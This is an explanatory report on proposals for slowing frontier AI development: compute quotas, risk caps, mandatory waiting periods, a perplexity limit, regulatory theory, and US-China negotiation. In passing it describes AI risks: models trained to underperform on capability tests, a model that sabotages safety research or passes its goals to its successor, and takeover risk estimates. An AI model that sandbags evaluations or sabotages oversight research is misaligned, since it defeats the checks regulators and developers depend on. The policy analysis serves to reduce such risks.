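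The pause would stop companies from improving their most capable models, including unreleased ones. A government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power for *inference*, or running finished models, for outside customers. People would keep the AI services they have, and companies would keep earning from them. The pause would hurt people waiting for better AI, such as a patient whose treatment depends on a more capable research model. AI Futures Project treats the pause as a stopgap and warns that companies could generate training data in advance and that engineers would keep making existing models more efficient.

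If the government set minimum shares instead, companies might have to spend, for example, 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% would, for an effective total of 10%. A company that now spends half its computing power on capabilities would see its effective effort fall by four-fifths and, by the square-root rule, its pace fall by 55%.

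But limiting the percentage of computing power doesn't limit the amount. If the company's computing power doubles every year, a tenth of it will equal half of today's total in about two years and four months. AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure the capabilities of the best models, including internal ones, and tighten the shares if progress is still too fast. Companies might train their models to do badly on these tests. The group thinks auditors could usually detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks and checking whether hidden ability appears.

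A regulator would have great difficulty telling safety research from capability research, so AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research. A company that counted capability research as safety would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. However, companies will be reluctant to run safety experiments on their real production systems if they have to publish how those systems work. The group would start with a 5% minimum, allow auditors to approve some redactions, and raise the minimum once the research seems to be mostly improving safety.

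A company could also get around the rule through a friendly customer, which could use the company's models to generate training data and send it back. To prevent this, companies would have to stop buying AI-generated data and stop training on their customers' data, and auditors inside the companies would have to check that they did.

### Capping the risk itself

A slow pace is only a proxy for safety, and AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer a direct limit on risk. Several independent assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an irreversible catastrophe in the coming period. The government would average their estimates and forbid the company from exceeding a maximum level of risk.

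As an illustration, the group suggests a 75% risk of AI takeover if companies go at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work. It assumes that this would take a year and a half, and that a risk cap could reduce the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, it arrives at an average risk allowance of roughly 1% per company per month.

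The monthly risk each company can be allowed to run depends heavily on how long the slowdown lasts. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, their combined risk reaches 40% after about 17 months. If the dangerous period lasts 30 months, each company must stay below about 0.6% a month to keep the combined risk at 40%.

These risks are enormous by the standards of other industries. The group notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

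A risk cap has advantages over a fixed share of computing power. A company could meet the cap by choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor, or by withdrawing a model caught misbehaving, and it could advance when it had good evidence of safety. Fixed shares add most of their extra time early, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research.

The disadvantage is that everything depends on the assessors' opinion. Nobody knows how to measure a 1% chance of an unprecedented event, and companies will press the assessors for lower estimates. A government could also use inflated estimates to punish a company it dislikes, and the company would struggle to prove the bias. The rule on computing shares is cruder, but it applies the same percentage to everyone, and an official who takes a bribe to ignore a violation is easier to catch.

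For the next few years, the cruder rule looks like the better choice for a country that doubts its regulators. AI Futures Project itself thinks a risk cap needs more preparation and may be hard to carry out well.

### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and InfoCom describe them, companies would have to:

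- assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally, as well as before release
- submit them to tests by public agencies or licensed outsiders, with authority to block unsafe models
- admit embedded evaluators
- wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop its successor
- meet safety thresholds before advancing beyond given levels of capability

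States could add stricter rules, and a company that followed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

He opposes a halt, but he argued in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

thezvi supports most of this but doubts that audits and risk reports will constrain a company that wants to evade them. Anthropic itself, he says, wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another as its real policy. He also reports that embedded evaluators have not received everything the phrase "employee-like access" promises, because companies have trade secrets to protect. That weakens the inspection on which both a law and a voluntary agreement depend.

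Others object to who is proposing the rules. Karpf asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the AI race when he called for slowing it down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder who fears that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow will let them shut out newcomers. Le Pogam adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but does not discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off.

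The suspicion about incumbents has some basis, because the leader is more likely to stay the leader if every company has to wait equally long. But the restrictions in Amodei's plan fall on whoever trains the most advanced models, which includes his own company. They would cause little delay for a newcomer well behind the frontier. Fixed costs such as audits and lawyers are a greater danger to newcomers, and a legislature could limit those costs by exempting small developers.

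Le Pogam's complaint about officials is harder to answer. A power to block training is valuable to any government that wants favours from an AI company. Courts, published reasons and time limits would reduce the danger of abuse, but they would also slow a regulator that has to act quickly.

### What a waiting period does

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. He likens the chain reaction to *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI model helps build a better successor. Today's models can't do this without people, but he thinks they may be able to soon.

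Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model to develop later ones. Safety work is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei said the period may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The legal wait he proposes, 60 to 90 days, would give people several times as long to study a model, and a qualified agency could extend it.

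AI Futures Project would go further. Under its rule, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could assist AI research.

A fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. Suppose one generation of models takes eight months to build, and each generation halves the time that the next one takes. If work on a successor can't start until the wait is over, five generations take:

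| Wait before each generation | Time for five generations | Time for the fifth alone |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15.5 months | 0.5 months |
| about 14 days | 18 months | 1 month |
| about 60 days | 25.5 months | 2.5 months |
| about 90 days | 30.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 9 months | 60.5 months | 9.5 months |

The 14-day wait lengthens the first generation by only 6% but doubles the length of the fifth. It also means that no generation can be shorter than 14 days, whereas without a wait they would keep shrinking towards zero.

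The table overstates the delay, because companies can keep working with older models and human researchers in the meantime. It also assumes the runaway improvement that the rule is meant to contain. If models don't speed up the development of their successors much, waiting slows progress only slightly, which could make the rule acceptable to people who think the danger is exaggerated.

AI Futures Project sees another benefit in making AI companies wait a long time before using new models in their own research. A model that intends to sabotage safety research, or to train its successor to share its goals, would get the opportunity later. The public would also be using new models before the companies could use them for research.

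Enforcement depends on what counts as research, which can be unclear. For example, an engineer might ask a new model to repair a program that others use for training. The exemption for safety work creates another loophole, since much of that work also makes models more capable. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these distinctions, but it would drop such exemptions if companies exploited them.

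### A limit measured by text prediction

A law or agreement based on AI capability needs a way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen, so a lower score is better.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 37%, on a geometric average. GPT-3.5 had that score, and GPT-4 scored 0.91. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, or 47%, it began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or close to 50%, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

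He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They might get there, for example, by developing a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

The measure has a clear advantage over limits on computing power because it also registers progress from better algorithms, but it covers only pretraining. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the progress between the two came from reasoning and other later stages of training. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have missed nearly all of that progress.

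Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and lists three others. Companies test on different texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Every text also contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much. Near the lowest score this allows, a small improvement may reflect a large gain in intelligence, so equally spaced limits would permit larger and larger gains.

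Rivals also have reasons to hesitate. Microsoft's head of AI says companies' scores aren't comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI measured its own models on its internal code, which outsiders can't inspect.

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman widened the proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the test for the first would be whether people can still monitor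 the models.

Their reason fits the earlier example of four companies. They write that OpenAI often makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

However, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, they don't specify an initial limit, a verifier or a penalty. They rely on an agreement between laboratories, whereas Amodei wants a law. Without a verifier, such an agreement leaves each company in the position that Altman and Brockman complain about. A published score would help start negotiations, but in its present form it could not settle a dispute over whether anyone had exceeded the limit.

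### The theory of speed limits

Economists have asked what rule a regulator should choose when it knows less than the companies it regulates. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo study a company that decides how far to scale up a technology whose harms are uncertain. The company learns about the technology's effects *by doing*, as it uses the technology more widely, and *by waiting*, since some side effects appear only with time.

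In the model, scaling up is irreversible, so a company that learns by doing may discover that the technology is harmful only when it can no longer scale back. Waiting to learn more keeps the option of stopping at a smaller scale, but delays the benefits if the technology turns out to be good.

The company and society agree on which outcomes are good and bad, but the company is more willing to take the risk. It may not bear all of the harm, or it may capture an unusually large share of the gains.

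Suppose a good technology is worth 10 to both society and the company, while a bad one does 10 in harm to society and only 4 to the company. If the chance that the technology is good is 40%, the expected value of going ahead is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 for society and 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 for the company. The company would want to go ahead if that chance were above about 29%, but society would want to only if it were above 50%.

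An *adaptive speed limit* caps how far the company may have scaled the technology at each date. As evidence arrives, the regulator moves the cap to the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has. It imposes no charge below the cap.

The first theorem shows that this rule gives society the best guaranteed result. Within the model's assumptions, the guarantee holds however the company learns and whatever its preferences are. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can beat the regulator's own best choice. The rest of the proof shows that private information never makes society worse off under the cap. The intuition from the example is that bad news that makes even the keener company slow down would also make society want to slow down.

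The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its rule. A regulator may announce a tax or a limit and later find that another policy would be better. A company that expects this can manipulate the regulator, for instance by scaling up quickly before it can act. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the best guarantee and also leaves the regulator with no better policy at any later point, whatever the company has done.

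This is good support for adjusting caps as the evidence changes, as Pachocki and AI Futures Project propose, rather than fixing a limit permanently. It is weaker support for a particular number of days, because the best cap depends on what the regulator knows.

The model assumes one regulator who shares society's goals, can see how far the company has gone, and can enforce the cap completely. AI has several regulators, and no government controls all the leading developers. The regulators first have to coordinate, because if the United States sets a strict cap and China a loose one, developers under the loose cap can eventually pass the others, however well each government follows the theorem.

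### Washington and Beijing in December 2026

As of the start of December 2026, the United States has no law that sets the pace of frontier AI development. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, finds support among the new members for heavy regulation of AI, but notes that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes this division will produce modest rules that don't sacrifice innovation.

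According to InfoCom, President Trump has argued for milder rules by citing the danger that China will catch up. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan has met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, by contrast, have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. According to Altman, laboratories agreed under its Accord on Super Intelligence to establish standards and best practices for safety. Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that a single company can endanger the public by retreating from voluntary commitments.

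The administration has also shown that it can stop a company quickly. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release as well. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

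Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, less accountable and less stable than ordinary law. They want Congress to create an expert agency. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, and Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. Such a body could start work sooner than an agency, but it would leave much of the rule-writing to the industry, which Karpf doesn't trust to do it.

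The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about the pace of its development. Amodei notes that in September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline can keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing AI development.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks the American lead is far too short for domestic pacing to make the risk very small, which he and his colleagues at AI Futures Project believe would take many years. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Under their plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume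 development as slowly as it could without losing.

Each side has reasons to distrust such a deal. Amodei worries that authoritarian governments might secretly break it, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is a precedent. A Chinese negotiator can reply that the United States asks for restraint while it blocks China's access to chips, and that a slowdown at present levels would preserve an American lead. Amodei's plan openly combines chip controls with a call for restraint. The controls may give China a reason to bargain if the United States offers to ease them, but China has less to gain from agreeing if they are permanent.

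Countries also find it harder to inspect each other than to inspect companies at home. A state can hide data centres or tamper with equipment in ways that a company under domestic law mostly can't. AI Futures Project therefore expects an international agreement to need checks built into the hardware, such as devices that monitor a data centre's network traffic, and recommends developing them now. Until they exist, a hastily arranged pause might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips, which would also cut off services people already use.

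### Whose pace would it be?

Even a well-enforced common rule must set one pace for groups that want different ones. Suppose five groups of equal size favour waits of 0, 14, 60, 90 and 270 days before a new model may help build its successor. Each group prefers whichever proposed wait is closest to its own.

If the five groups decide by majority, they choose a wait of 60 days, because every other proposal loses to it. Three of the groups prefer this to no wait, and the other two would prefer no wait. If the agreement has to be unanimous, the group that wants no wait blocks it. If the groups decide by majority but the one that favours 14 days has a veto, that group will accept at most 28 days, because anything longer is further from 14 days than no wait is.

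The supply of advanced chips passes through companies and governments in several countries, and any of them can restrict it. A sole supplier could make the wait it prefers a condition of sale. With control divided, a company or government that wants a 90-day wait can't stop another from insisting on 270 days, or make buyers in a third country keep to the terms once they have the chips.

Winning a larger share of the votes gives a group only limited influence over the result. If the group that favours a 270-day wait grows from 20% to 29% of the electorate, at the expense of the group that wants no wait, the majority still chooses 60 days. Once the group's share passes 30%, the result jumps to 90 days, a third of the wait the group wanted.
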